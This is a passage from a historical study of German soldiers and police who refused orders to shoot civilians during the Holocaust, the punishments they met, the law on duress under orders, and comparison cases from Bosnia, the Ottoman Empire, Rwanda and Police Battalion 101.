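Officers were also better placed to refuse. When the SD wanted men for a shooting, it asked their commander, who could telephone his headquarters before the shooting began. An enlisted man might first learn of the task at the site, with the officer who had given the order standing next to him. Officers were also easier for prosecutors to trace and more likely to be worth questioning about a massacre, so they are probably overrepresented in the files. The 57 cases are therefore weak evidence that officers were more willing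 to refuse.

In 12 of the 48 outright refusals, a commander also ordered his unit not to take part, which kept a whole platoon, company or battalion out of the killing. In most of the others, the man refused only for himself.

### Demanding an order or a sentence

The Order Police, Germany's uniformed police, recalled Bernhard Griese, a retired police major, when war broke out. In 1941 he commanded Police Battalion 323, which operated around Georgenburg, near the East Prussian border. An SD officer there asked him for men to help execute Jews. Griese told his senior captain not to release anyone without his direct order and left at once for his headquarters in Königsberg. He came back with a written order, signed by Major General Karl Franz, to provide men only if the SD could show him a written order from his own commander.

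By then the SD had shot the 365 Jews itself. The SS and police opened an investigation into Griese's failure to cooperate but dropped it after he testified. Kitterman adds that Griese received the Knight's Cross, a high German decoration, "shortly after" the refusal. TracesOfWar's *Griese, Bernhard (Waffen SS)*, a summary of his career, dates the award to 3 May 1942, at least eight months after the refusal, so the award is weak evidence of how his superiors saw the episode.

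Griese told the story in 1959, but Franz had already referred to it in testimony three years earlier, which makes it more credible. It is less clear that Griese objected to the murder of Jews. His demand was about who had the right to command his men, and a signature from Königsberg would have met it. His later career is another reason for caution. As a regimental commander in Marseille in January 1943, he took part in meetings where the SS and the French police planned mass arrests and the destruction of the old port district, according to a booklet for the eightieth anniversary (Ville de Marseille, 2023). On 24 January the Germans put 1,642 people, half of them Jews, on a train to the camp at Compiègne, and a photograph shows Griese at the station during the operation with Karl Oberg, the head of the SS in France. Five days later Griese signed the notice that the demolition would begin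 on 1 February.

The police major at Sumy demanded that the SS produce a court's sentence against the Jews he was to shoot, and that a judge and a representative of the prosecution attend the execution. He took "execution" in its legal sense, and since no court had tried the victims, his demand amounted to a refusal. After refusing a second time, he informed his regiment, so his superiors heard about it from him first.

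Kitterman tentatively identifies the major as Anton Perger. He cites testimony that Perger gave in December 1955 to the compensation chamber of a Stuttgart court, and the records of a later trial in Koblenz. This is one of the less secure cases among the refusals he describes at length, though the method is plausible for a policeman trained in criminal procedure.

### Dern and Schreiber

Friedrich Dern commanded a Waffen-SS battalion that escorted Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. A few days after the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, the senior SS and police commander in Lemberg ordered one of Dern's companies to a meeting point on the Vistula. Second Lieutenant Schreiber led it there and rejoined the battalion in Lublin the same evening. He told Dern that part of his company had spent the day shooting Jews and Poles, and that he would not carry out such an execution again or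 make his men do so, who were trained to fight.

That evening Dern wrote to the SS operational headquarters in Berlin, enclosing Schreiber's account and refusing to let his battalion serve as executioners in future. Both officers acted only after some of their men had killed. The company and its commander seem not to have known beforehand why they were marching to the river, which may be why the refusal came afterwards.

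Because Dern put his refusal in writing, no one could later say he had misunderstood his orders, and headquarters had to respond. Within days it dissolved the battalion and divided the companies among other SS formations. Oswald Pohl, a senior SS general, reprimanded Dern in person and posted him to Kirkenes, in the far north of Norway. Kitterman's account rests mainly on what Dern told investigators in March 1960. Breaking up a battalion after a clash with Berlin should have left written records, but Kitterman cites none.

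### Entrich and Riebstein

Walter Entrich, an officer of the rural police, arrived at Lutsk in occupied Ukraine in April 1943. He and his superior, Lieutenant Colonel Helmut Riebstein, often talked about the executions that had taken place there before their time. About 450 Jews were still alive in the district of Vladimir-Volynsk, and the two men expected that an order to kill them would eventually come. They agreed to reject it as unlawful and keep their units out of the killings.

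In late autumn, as the front moved back towards them, the regional SS and police leader, Günther, asked Entrich whether he was prepared to "liquidate" the remaining Jews. Entrich refused and called it illegal. Günther tried and failed to persuade him. Riebstein commended Entrich afterwards, and nobody asked either of them again.

Most men had to decide within minutes, often without knowing what their superior would do. Entrich had months, and he knew that his immediate superior agreed with him. Günther had also phrased the matter as a question, which is easier to refuse than an order. The source for Entrich's case is his own testimony of December 1960, in which he did not say what happened to the 450 people.

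### The bridge at Przemyśl

Albert Battel joined the Nazi Party in May 1933, but a few years later a Party court warned him for lending money to a Jewish lawyer. In 1942 he was a 51-year-old first lieutenant at the army headquarters in Przemyśl. His habit of befriending Jews had angered the Gestapo and his immediate superiors. He had no senior officer who would listen to him until Major Max Liedtke took over as local commander, according to *Liedtke, Max*, an account by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority.

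When the Gestapo sealed off the ghetto that July, Battel proposed that the army declare a state of siege as the legal basis for closing the bridge over the San, and Liedtke agreed. According to Yad Vashem's *Dr. Albert Battel*, the bridge was the only way into the ghetto, and when an SS detachment tried to cross, the sergeant-major in charge threatened to open fire unless it withdrew. Meanwhile, army trucks fetched the Jews whom Battel was taking out of the ghetto, according to the Jewish Foundation for the Righteous' *Albert Battel*. Both organisations date the confrontation to 26 July, while Kitterman dates it to the 24th.

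The order that Liedtke issued at Battel's urging put Jews who worked for the army under military protection. It said that they should have food and housing "so that they remain able to work". On paper, the headquarters was protecting its labour force, which gave the army a stake in the dispute and Liedtke a justification to give his superiors. Battel did more than the other officers here, since he stopped an operation that nobody had ordered him to join. Unlike them, he had an army post with armed men whom the SS could not command. The protection lasted only a short time, and Battel and Liedtke later had to hand the workers over to the SS.

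Battel's case is also the best documented of the five. SS officers complained to Himmler's personal staff, which investigated his past and kept the correspondence. In October 1942 Himmler wrote to Martin Bormann, who ran the Party's central office, that he meant to have Battel arrested after the war. Battel's enemies wrote these papers at the time and had no reason to flatter him.

### Were the Order Police exempt?

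If accurate, one of Kitterman's cases would change our understanding of the whole Order Police. In the summer of 1941 an officer telephoned the Order Police's regional headquarters in Cracow. Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader in Lublin, had ordered him to execute Soviet prisoners and Jews, and he did not want to do it. The chief of staff, Rudolf Müller-Bönigk, told him not to. Müller-Bönigk's superior, Major General Riege, then called the officer and told him that if Globocnik repeated the order, he should reply that the Order Police were not hangman's servants for the SS. Kurt Daluege, the head of the Order Police in Berlin, supposedly shared this view and informed Himmler, who agreed that Order Police units would not take part in executions.

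Elsewhere Kitterman mentions an order from Daluege to the same effect, which several refusers knew about. He also says that the refusal at Sumy, some months later, led to an order keeping all units of the Schutzpolizei, the urban branch of the Order Police, out of executions. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because if Himmler had already exempted the whole force in the summer of 1941, the major at Sumy should not have needed to argue, and a new order should not have been necessary.

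Records from the time show police battalions shooting Jews throughout that summer. Instytut Pileckiego's *Oddziały i placówki szkoleniowe Policji Porządkowej Orpo / Pełnomocnik ds. zwalczania partyzantki*, an archive's description of German police files, lists the papers of Police Battalion 322. These include instructions on an order of 11 July 1941 to shoot all male Jews aged 17 to 45 convicted of looting, lists of executions of Jews, prisoners of war and civilians, and a report dated 3 August on the shooting of Jews and communist officials around Białowieża, in eastern Poland. Griese's battalion relieved Battalion 322 on 17 August, the historian Philip Blood writes in *Birds of Prey*. Blood also quotes a British intelligence summary of German police radio traffic from the second half of August, in which executions of Jews were "so recurrent a feature" that the analysts gave them their own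 heading.

On 13 September Daluege himself warned his commanders that the enemy might be reading their signals and told them to stop sending "exact figures of executions" by radio, The Independent reported from the decrypts. The warning makes little sense if his units had no executions to report. The order that Lieutenant Hornig refused that November came from a police battalion commander, in the same part of Poland where the Order Police had supposedly won its exemption. Reserve Police Battalion 101 was shooting Jews there the following summer.

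The killing also depended on men like these. The Einsatzgruppen had only about 3,000 personnel for the entire eastern front, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mass Shootings of Jews during the Holocaust* describes the manpower of the other German units, including the police battalions, as essential. The museum's *Order Police Battalion 101* adds that the Order Police helped deport Jews to the killing centres. Himmler could hardly have kept a general promise to exempt them without finding thousands of other men.

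The source for his agreement is Müller-Bönigk, who testified in a murder investigation in September 1964, 23 years after the telephone call. By then Himmler was dead, and a senior police officer had good reason to remember the force as unwilling. The telephone call is easier to believe because it is a specific incident with an unflattering end. Globocnik complained, and Riege lost his post in Cracow within two months. Riege had probably left by the time Hornig received his order.

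Some police generals probably objected to lending their men to the SD and protected subordinates who agreed with them, and Himmler or Daluege may have given way in a particular dispute. There may have been a written order that a policeman who wanted to refuse could cite, much as Hornig cited paragraph 47. But it did not stop commanders who were willing to shoot. The paper that Griese brought back from Königsberg, the only such order whose terms Kitterman describes, allowed his men to take part in executions if the SD first got his commander's permission.

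## What happened to those who refused

Kitterman found no proof in any of his 85 cases that a man had lost his life for refusing to kill civilians or prisoners, and in 49 of them the refuser reported no bad consequences. The finding is well supported for German soldiers and policemen, although most of the evidence comes from men who survived. It applies poorly to places such as Bosnia in 1995, where a refuser's own squad could threaten to shoot him along with the victims.

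### The consequences on record

Kitterman sorted the outcomes into ten groups, which again overlap.

| Consequence | Cases |
|---|---|
| No bad consequence | 49 |
| Reprimand, or a threat that came to nothing | 15 |
| Transfer to another unit or back to Germany | 14 |
| Demotion, or no further promotion | 7 |
| House arrest or an investigation, later dropped | 5 |
| Other duties at the killing, such as driving or guarding | 4 |
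| Posting to a combat unit as punishment | 3 |
| Resignation or removal from a post | 3 |
| Break-up of the refuser's unit | 2 |
| Concentration camp | 1 |

Superiors who reacted at all usually scolded the man, threatened him or transferred him. A transfer often took him back to Germany, which was hardly a punishment, and several refusers were later promoted. Dern, the SS officer whom Pohl had sent to the far north of Norway, was commanding a battalion again by December 1941 and later commanded a regiment. But a nurse who refused to take part in the regime's "euthanasia" killings ended up in a lower-paid post, and Battel's superiors reprimanded him for closing the bridge at Przemyśl and sent him to a front-line unit. Four refusers did not have to shoot but still took part in the crime, because their superiors made them drive officers to the site, dig the pit or help seal off the area.

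One of the three men sent to the front as a punishment died in action. Kitterman does not count him as killed for refusing, since front-line service was common for German men. That is reasonable, though his posting was a punishment. Counting him would make one death in 85 cases, or just over 1%.

Kitterman does not break the outcomes down by rank. Most of the refusers he studied were officers, so the table may be a better guide to the treatment of officers than of enlisted men.

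Jäger's overlapping study gave similar results. In 54 of his 103 cases, nothing bad happened to the man who refused. In another 35, he was reprimanded, transferred, sent to combat, demoted or promoted more slowly. In the other 14, witnesses originally claimed serious harm, such as a death sentence, a threat of shooting, or being sent to a concentration camp or punishment unit. Investigators disproved some of these claims and found that in others the man had suffered for a different reason. Kitterman does not say whether these findings account for all 14 cases.

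In a later lecture at Brigham Young University, Kitterman put the total at 135 individuals or groups who had refused, still with no one killed for it, according to Deseret News. He said German military authorities had handed down 50,000 death sentences, some for offences as minor as stealing mail, but had shot nobody for refusing to kill innocent people.

Some superiors barely reacted. In October 1941 Josef Sibille, a 47-year-old teacher, commanded a company of the 691st Infantry Regiment in Belarus. His battalion commander, Major Alfred Commichau, ordered him to kill the Jews in his area. After a sleepless night Sibille replied that neither he nor anyone in his company would do it. Commichau told him to be tougher and gave him three days, but Sibille refused again. Five days later he reported to Commichau, who did not mention the matter. Sibille later heard that he had been considered "a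 bit soft", according to HistoryNet's account of research by the historian Waitman Wade Beorn.

### Klaus Hornig

Lieutenant Nikolaus (Klaus) Hornig is the only man in the table who was sent to a concentration camp. In November 1941 he refused to shoot Soviet prisoners, telling his battalion commander that he could not do it as a jurist, a Catholic and an army officer. He then called his officers and men together and told them that he had refused. He said that shooting defenceless people was a crime and smacked of the methods of the GPU, the Soviet secret police. Hornig left the site, and his commander searched for him but could not find him.

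Hornig's superiors transferred him home. In early May 1942, six months after the refusal, the SS general Josias zu Waldeck ordered his arrest. An SS and police court at Kassel tried him that November for disobedience and, above all, for *Wehrkraftzersetzung*, undermining the fighting spirit of the troops. It sentenced him to three or four years in prison. A second trial in March 1945 raised the sentence to six or seven. Himmler signed neither sentence, perhaps because he found them too mild, so neither took effect. The SS held Hornig in Buchenwald from November 1942 at the latest until the end of the war. It classed him as under investigation, and he kept his rank and officer's pay.

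According to a harsher account in Deseret News, Hornig screamed at the killers to stop, hid French Jews under his bed, and escaped death because the camp was liberated before an order for his execution arrived. The account also includes him among officers who were stripped of rank, which contradicts Kitterman's article. A newspaper summary of a lecture is weak evidence for an execution order, and Kitterman's article, which draws on Hornig's testimony and a letter from him, does not mention one.

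Kitterman argues that Hornig was punished for teaching his men the law, not for refusing. The distinction matters because Kitterman could not document a single case in which the regime shot or injured a man, or sent him to a camp, for refusing. Some evidence supports his reading. Both of Hornig's sentences were for undermining morale, and other officers kept whole units out of the killing without being sent to a camp. Speaking against the regime could certainly be more dangerous than refusing to kill. In June 1942 the army executed Michael Kitzelmann, another Catholic lieutenant, for undermining morale after he had spoken against the regime.

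But the charges against Hornig included disobedience, and Kitterman himself writes elsewhere in the article that Hornig "was arrested for refusal to carry out orders". The speech is also hard to separate from the refusal, because a platoon leader who declines an order on behalf of thirty men has to tell them something. The prosecutors may also have had a reason to prefer the morale charge. Hornig could cite Paragraph 47 in his defense against the disobedience charge, and a court that took that defense seriously would have had to decide whether shooting the prisoners was a crime.

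The SS seems to have punished Hornig for the way he refused, in front of subordinates and on the ground that the order was illegal. A man who pleaded weak nerves did not challenge the order's authority. Hornig spent about three years in custody, so Kitterman's closing claim that the regime's coercive powers proved "impotent or ineffective" in every documented refusal is too strong.

### Real danger and sincere fear

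German criminal law excused a man who committed a crime because he could not otherwise escape a present danger to life or limb. Defendants who pleaded *Befehlsnotstand* (duress under orders) relied on this rule. The American judges who tried the Einsatzgruppen leaders at Nuremberg in 1947 and 1948 accepted the principle. They wrote that no law obliges an innocent man to give up his life to avoid committing a crime he condemns, but that the threat must be imminent, real and inevitable. Kitterman's and Jäger's findings make it very hard for a German defendant to meet that condition.

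A court heard the same conclusion in 1958, before either study appeared. At the trial of ten former members of a killing squad in Ulm, the court asked the historian Hans-Günther Seraphim whether SS men who refused to kill had faced prosecution or death. Arbeitskreis für Landeskunde/Landesgeschichte's *Prozess-Gutachten zum „Befehlsnotstand“* reprints parts of his opinion. In twelve years of research, he had found no case of such a prosecution, and none in which refusing an extermination order had led to an SS leader being killed or injured. He did not consider punitive transfers, expulsion from the SS or a reputation for softness to be serious consequences.

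Seraphim concluded from Himmler's speeches that the SS saw this kind of refusal as a sign of weak character or worn-out nerves, which, unlike disloyalty, did not deserve death. This fits the SS regulation that released men from firing squads on psychological grounds, and also what Sibille heard about himself, although he served in the army.

The expert, Seraphim, had little doubt that some SS men had lived in fear of what might happen if they refused, so he did not conclude that every defendant who spoke of fear was lying. The SS did kill some of its own members and send others to concentration camps, usually for embezzlement, theft and other ordinary crimes. A man who heard that a comrade had disappeared might not have heard why. Seraphim thought members of the Security Police could judge the real risk better than most, though even they lacked a full picture. He had less sympathy for a general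 plea of terror, since the SS had itself terrorized others.

The fear mattered because West German courts could also excuse a man who wrongly but honestly believed he was in danger, a defense called putative duress. A defendant could admit that no one had ever been killed for refusing and still go free if the court could not disprove that he had believed otherwise at the time. The Ulm court convicted all ten men as accomplices. But in January 1964, judges in Munich released seven of the eight men accused of serving at the Belzec death camp because they could not rule out that the men had believed their lives were at risk. Only the eighth, Josef Oberhauser, stood trial, and he was sentenced to four and a half years.

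Some of the fear must have been genuine. In about one in six of Kitterman's cases, the refuser was reprimanded or threatened, and a policeman whose officer mentioned a concentration camp could not know that the officer would probably do nothing. But a man who feared punishment and also hated the killing could try to avoid it without openly refusing. A defendant who had not tried, and had perhaps accepted a promotion, had a much weaker claim that he took part only out of fear.

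### Could the files have missed the dead?

Kitterman usually relies on the refuser's own testimony, which would miss anyone killed for refusing. An officer who shot a private for disobedience in a Ukrainian village could have reported him as killed by partisans. The case of the drunken officer who drew his pistol shows that such a killing was possible.

If the files are a fair sample of all refusers, finding no deaths in 85 cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.5% on the share who died for refusing. At any higher rate, the chance of finding no deaths in 85 cases would be below one in twenty (0.965^85 is roughly 0.05). The bound is 2.2% for Kitterman's later total of 135 cases, and about 10% for the 28 cases of enlisted men among the original 85, because there are fewer of them.

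If refusers who were killed were one-tenth as likely to enter the files as those who lived, the upper bound on the share killed rises from 3.5% to about 26% for a sample of 85 cases. With 135 cases it is about 18%. For example, if 260 of 1,000 refusers died, and the files recorded one in ten of the 740 survivors but one in a hundred of the dead, they would hold 74 survivors and two or three of the dead. The dead would then make up about 3.4% of the recorded cases, and a sample of 85 could still contain none.

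These figures are upper limits, not estimates, because zero deaths in 85 cases would also be the result if no refuser had ever died. The best reason to doubt that a factor of ten is realistic is that defence lawyers badly needed a case in which a refuser was killed, since one proven execution for refusing would have helped hundreds of accused men. They had decades to find one, and former comrades had every incentive to remember. A killed refuser's case was therefore in one respect more likely to reach a courtroom than a living refuser's. Jäger's study includes 14 claims of serious harm, so witnesses did bring such stories forward, and investigators checked them.

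The absence of records is stronger evidence against formal executions than against shootings on the spot. A court-martial involved judges, a prosecutor, a file and a notice to the family, and it would be strange if every trace of such cases had vanished while the records of thousands of other death sentences survived. A shooting on the spot could more easily have gone unrecorded, especially in a unit that was later destroyed. The evidence makes it very unlikely that the German forces had a policy of executing men who refused to kill civilians. Individual officers may have committed a few unrecorded murders, but the evidence contradicts the common belief that men who refused were normally killed.

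The finding also applies only to refusal. The army executed Sergeant Anton Schmid in April 1942 for helping Jews escape from the Vilnius ghetto. The regime treated such intervention as far more serious than refusing to shoot.

### The stories of Otto Schimek and Josef Schulz

Two stories of soldiers executed for refusing became famous, but the records support neither. A German firing squad shot Otto Schimek, a nineteen-year-old private from Vienna, in southern Poland in November 1944. After the war, people came to believe that he had died for refusing to shoot Polish civilians. His supposed grave at Machowa became a place of pilgrimage, and Cardinal König travelled from Vienna to pray there. *A failed martyr—and a real hero?* (Ascherson, 1987) reports that Austrian journalists checked the army's archives and court-martial records and found no evidence that Schimek had refused to take part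 in an execution. He had run away from his unit, hidden among Polish civilians for a few weeks, and been caught and shot for desertion.

Accounts of Schimek's refusal conflict. In one, he refused to shoot civilian hostages, and in another he spared a family who had fed Polish resistance fighters. According to Ziemia Dębicka, a local website, he refused to execute two partisans he had been hiding, then turned down a pardon that required him to kill hostages. Much of the story comes from his sister, who was not there. An exhumation in the 1990s showed that the man in his supposed grave was much older than Schimek.

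Schimek did dislike killing. He wrote to his mother that he would aim away so as not to hit anyone, and his comrades bullied him for such views. By this report's definitions, that would make him an evader in combat, but the army shot him for desertion. Deserters could have similar reasons to men who refused to kill civilians, but the penalty was entirely different.

The second story concerns a firing squad that shot sixteen partisans at Smederevska Palanka, in occupied Serbia, on 20 July 1941. A photograph seems to show a German soldier without helmet or belt walking towards the victims. West German magazines published the pictures in the 1960s and asked readers who the soldier was. A member of parliament named him as Corporal Josef Schulz of the 714th Infantry Division, and Schulz's brother agreed. In Yugoslavia, Schulz became the subject of a film, and his name went on a memorial beside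 those of the partisans.

Some of his former comrades denied that the man in the picture was Schulz. The Ludwigsburg prosecutors opened a separate file on the question, according to Instytut Pileckiego's archive entry *Sprawdzenie rzekomego stanu wyższej konieczności spowodowanego otrzymaniem rozkazu w przypadku J. Schulza*, and rejected the identification in 1972. Army records show that Schulz died on 19 July, and his unit reported the death at two in the morning on the 20th, before the execution. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's caption for the photograph, he died of wounds from the previous day, though the caption dates the picture to August.

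An eyewitness described a German officer arguing furiously with a soldier whose uniform had no insignia, so something may have happened that morning that the records do not explain. But the evidence that another, unnamed German died with the partisans is thin. It rests partly on military equipment in the grave and a lost identity tag. Townspeople once thought one of the dead was the German because of his first name, but he turned out to be a Croat.

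### Branjevo farm

Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old Bosnian Croat, served in a sabotage unit of the Bosnian Serb army. On 16 July 1995, a few days after the army captured Srebrenica, his superiors sent him and several others to a collective farm at Branjevo, near Pilica. Buses brought Bosnian Muslim prisoners there all day, and soldiers lined them up in a field and shot hundreds of them dead. Erdemović recalled killing about 70, according to International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*.

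Erdemović pleaded guilty before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) but said he had first refused. The appeal judgment (ICTY, 1997) quotes the others as telling him, "line up with them and we will kill you too". He said he had thought of his wife and nine-month-old son. The account is his own, but he is easier to believe than most because he confessed to the killings before any prosecutor had charged him with them.

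Later the same day an officer ordered the squad to go to a public hall in Pilica and kill about 500 more prisoners. Erdemović refused again, and this time some of his comrades backed him. Nobody carried out the earlier threat. Men from another town killed the prisoners at the hall while he sat in a nearby café. Within about a week a soldier from his own unit shot and badly wounded him in a bar, but it is not clear that the shooting was connected to his refusal.

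His refusal in the afternoon does not prove that he could have refused in the morning, because the situations differed. At the farm he objected alone, among armed men who had already begun or were about to begin killing. By the afternoon he had companions who also wanted to stop, and the officer had other men to send. The danger of refusing changed within a few hours, even within the same squad, so general figures on refusal cannot establish what danger one man faced at a given moment.

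The tribunal sentenced Erdemović to ten years in 1996. On appeal, the judges ruled three to two that duress could not clear a soldier who had killed innocent people, although it could reduce his sentence. The appeal chamber found no rule of customary international law on the point, according to the ICTY transcript, so each side had to argue from other grounds.

The *Joint Separate Opinion of Judge McDonald and Judge Vohrah* (1997), part of the majority, surveyed national laws and found them divided. Countries in the English legal tradition generally refuse to accept duress as a defence to murder, while many others allow it. The two judges therefore based their decision on policy. They wanted international law to give soldiers a clear prohibition and civilians the fullest protection, and they refused to weigh the number of lives saved against the number lost. Judge Li reached the same result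 in a separate opinion.

Cassese (1997) argued in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* that if no special rule excludes killing from the defence of duress, the general rules on duress apply to it. He set strict conditions. The threat must be immediate and grave, the accused must have had no other way out and must not have brought the situation on himself, and the crime must not be out of proportion to the threat. A man who kills another to save himself will usually fail the last condition. But if the victims will die whatever he does, refusing only adds his own death to theirs, and Cassese thought the law should not require him to sacrifice his life.

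Cassese and the majority disagree about whether it matters that someone else would have done the killing. Cassese's exception covers a man who would have been replaced at once, which nearly every member of a firing squad can claim. At the Pilica hall the claim was true. The majority's rule rules out that excuse, but it can convict a man who may have had no real alternative. Cassese's approach is fairer to a man in Erdemović's position, if the court requires proof of the threat. Most of the German defendants would lose under it, because no one had threatened them in that way.

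The judges also found that Erdemović had not understood the charge to which he pleaded guilty, and sent the case back. He then pleaded guilty to a war crime instead of a crime against humanity, and in March 1998 he was sentenced to five years in prison. The new trial chamber accepted that he had faced a real risk of death and, according to ICTY (1998), treated the threat as a reason for leniency. The judges called him "reformable" (ICTY, *Drazen Erdemovic sentenced to 5 Years of imprisonment*, 1998).

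### Refusal outside the German forces

The German evidence shows that a state can carry out mass murder without killing the soldiers who refuse to help. The Nazi regime executed thousands of its own men for other offences but spared those who refused to shoot civilians. They were safe because the SS could usually find other men to do the shooting and regarded refusers as weak, and because disputes tended to pass through headquarters and courts that kept records and followed some rules. An army without those conditions may treat refusers quite differently, and even an army that has them cannot always protect a man from his comrades. Silas Soule, an American captain who refused to join a massacre in 1864, was killed by a gunman in Denver the next year.

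Some of the clearest cases of people being killed for refusing are from the Ottoman Empire in 1915, where the victims were mostly civil officials. Mehmed Reshid, the governor of Diyarbekir province, was among the most violent organisers of the deportation and murder of the Armenians. Hüseyin Nesimi, who governed the district of Lice under him, refused to take part. Reshid summoned him to the provincial capital that June, and gunmen murdered him on the way. Historians also hold Reshid responsible for the deaths of several others, including the official in charge of Derik.

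These men had more power to obstruct than a soldier in a firing squad, because a district governor who refused could hold up the deportation of a whole population, and Reshid could not simply pass the order to the next man in line. Even so, death was not the usual punishment. Celal Bey, who opposed the deportations as governor of Aleppo and then of Konya, lost both posts but not his life. Ordinary people could face worse threats. That July the commander of the Ottoman Third Army announced that any Muslim who sheltered an Armenian would be hanged in front of his own house, while officials and soldiers who did the same would be dismissed and court-martialed.

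In Rwanda in 1994 the pressure to kill often came from neighbours. Local officials, soldiers and militiamen went from house to house collecting Hutu men for patrols and roadblocks, and sent them to kill Tutsi. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators for *The Order of Genocide* (2006), and they most often said they had joined in because of pressure from other Hutu. Men said they had feared fines, beatings, the loss of their property or death. These fears had some basis, since soldiers and militias had been killing Hutu opponents of the regime from the first day, including the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana.

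The prisoners Straus interviewed had the same motive to stress coercion as the defendants at Ulm, and since all of them had taken part, their interviews cannot show how often people who refused were killed. Other evidence suggests that the punishment for refusing varied a great deal. Killers from the Nyamata area told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld that a man who missed a day's killing could pay a fine. Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the violence, roughly one in six or seven adult Hutu men. Most of the other Hutu men survived, though militia leaders had never come to many of their homes to recruit them.

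## How common refusal was

Historians cannot calculate a rate of refusal for any large army because they don't know how many men were ordered to kill civilians or how many refused. West German prosecutors recorded a refusal when a witness or defendant happened to mention it, and had little reason to search for others. Evasion left even less evidence. The number of men who received such orders is just as uncertain. Westermann, in *Nazis*, a review of research on German perpetrators, warns that historians may never know what percentage of the Wehrmacht, the German armed forces, took part directly in atrocities.

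Dividing the known cases by the number of perpetrators gives a misleadingly low rate of refusal. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen estimated that more than 100,000 Germans took part in exterminating the Jews, in a lecture published in *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier 1996). Kitterman's 85 cases amount to less than 0.1% of that total. But in *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning estimated that 10 to 20% of a single police battalion did not become killers, which would be 50 to 100 men. Although that battalion was unusual because its commander let men opt out, the comparison suggests that the trial files miss most of the men elsewhere who quietly kept out of the shooting.

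The frequency of refusal can be measured as the share of men who refused, the share of units with at least one refuser, or the share of orders that nobody carried out. These measures can differ widely for the same massacre. In the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942, between 2 and 3% of the men in a police battalion stepped out when their commander offered to excuse them. The battalion therefore counts as a unit with refusers, but the others had carried out the order in full by nightfall.

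How common refusal appears also depends on the size of the unit. If one man in fifty would refuse and each man decides on his own, the chance that a squad of ten contains at least one refuser is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. For a company of 140 men it is about 94%, and a division of 15,000 would almost certainly contain one. One historian could report that every division had refusers and another that 98% of soldiers obeyed, and both would be right. Real soldiers also watch one another before they decide, so refusals cluster in some units and are absent from others.

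### Reserve Police Battalion 101 at Józefów

The battalion is the best case available because its roster survived and investigators knew who had belonged to it. Most of its men came from Hamburg, and many still lived there when the city's prosecutors investigated them between 1962 and 1972. Browning read the interrogations of 210 men out of slightly fewer than 500, and about 125 of the interrogations were detailed. He found many of the accounts unusually frank but concluded that some men had lied. The rank and file were mostly dockers, lorry drivers, salesmen and clerks whom the army considered too old for the front. Their average age was 39, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

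On 12 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told his officers that the next day in Józefów the battalion would send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot the other Jews there, about 1,500 women, children and old people. A reserve lieutenant told Trapp's adjutant that he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children, and asked for another assignment. Browning calls him Buchmann, a pseudonym required by German privacy rules. Buchmann got the job of escorting the labourers to Lublin.

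*One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs how Trapp addressed the whole battalion at dawn with tears in his eyes. He said that he did not like the order but that it came from above, and he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. After a pause one man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and another ten or twelve men came forward and handed in their rifles. Between 11 and 13 of the nearly 500 men therefore refused at the outset. They count as refusers because they declined openly, although they had their commander's permission and ran much less risk than the soldiers who refused at the ditch in My Lai.

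Many more dropped out once they knew that they would have to shoot. In First Company several men went to their first sergeant, who gave them guard duty instead. Two others, both fathers, asked their captain, who told them that they could lie down beside the victims. The sergeant relieved them at midday anyway, along with a number of older men. In Second Company a sergeant repeated Trapp's offer just before the shooting, and nobody accepted it. Others dropped out after the killing began. A barber could not shoot his first victim, and a cigarette salesman stopped after one. A tailor asked to be released after talking to the mother and daughter he was supposed to kill and learning that they were Germans from Kassel. Another man took part in about ten shootings before he began missing so often that his sergeant let him go. The members of one squad asked to stop after each had killed between ten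 and twenty people.

Others evaded the order. Some men hid in the Catholic priest's garden until they feared someone would notice they were gone. Some spent as long as possible searching houses, and at least one loitered near the trucks, trying to look busy, while his comrades swore at him. A policeman with the pseudonym Franz Kastenbaum shot three people, missed the fourth on purpose, ran into the woods and vomited. He stayed there undetected for two or three hours. Kastenbaum at first told investigators that he remembered nothing about killing Jews in Poland. His evasion is on record only because he later went to the prosecutor's office uninvited and described it.

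Because of men like Kastenbaum, Browning could only estimate the total. He applied the range of 10 to 20% to the men assigned to the firing squads at Józefów, citing a sergeant who had excused as many as five men out of forty or fifty. He also used the range for a larger group, the whole battalion during its time in Poland, writing that perhaps 10%, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. Far fewer than 500 men received an order to join a firing squad at Józefów, because Third Company spent the day guarding the village and the market place.

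The estimate also covers only shooting. Browning writes that, except for the most open critics, men who would not shoot still had to cordon off ghettos and drive people from their homes. Even Buchmann helped with the operation at Józefów, though he later told Trapp that he would join no further action without an explicit order. He and his men marched some 300 labourers to the railway while the firing squads began shooting the families the labourers had left behind. If only men who took no part in the operation counted as refusers, the rate at Józefów would be close to zero.

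By another standard, most of the battalion disobeyed that morning. Trapp had ordered the men to shoot infants on the spot while clearing the houses. Witnesses disagreed, but several said that almost everyone tacitly avoided doing so and let mothers carry their babies to the marketplace. No officer intervened, though a captain complained afterwards that his men had not been energetic enough. The mothers and babies were then taken to the forest with the others. These policemen could be counted as evading orders, but many of them took part in the killing a few hours later.

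After Józefów, refusals become even harder to track because officers stopped giving the order to men who were likely to refuse it. For small shootings they asked for volunteers or picked men they knew were willing. The man who had stepped forward first went on almost every operation against partisans but not on the "Jew hunts", the patrols that searched the forests for Jews in hiding, and he suspected this was because of his behaviour at Józefów. There were exceptions, such as an officer who put a man in a firing squad precisely because he had not yet shot anyone. But refusers were mostly no longer given the order, so a count of refusals in later massacres would make them seem to have disappeared.

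Browning did not think Józefów was typical, and knew of no other commander who had so openly invited his men to stay out of a killing. Goldhagen, however, said that men in at least nine police battalions had learned that they did not have to kill. Both can be right, since a company officer's remark is much less open than a major's offer to his assembled battalion. But Goldhagen's lecture gives no figures for how many men in those battalions opted out, so the estimate for Battalion 101 can't be compared with theirs.

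### Goldhagen's objections

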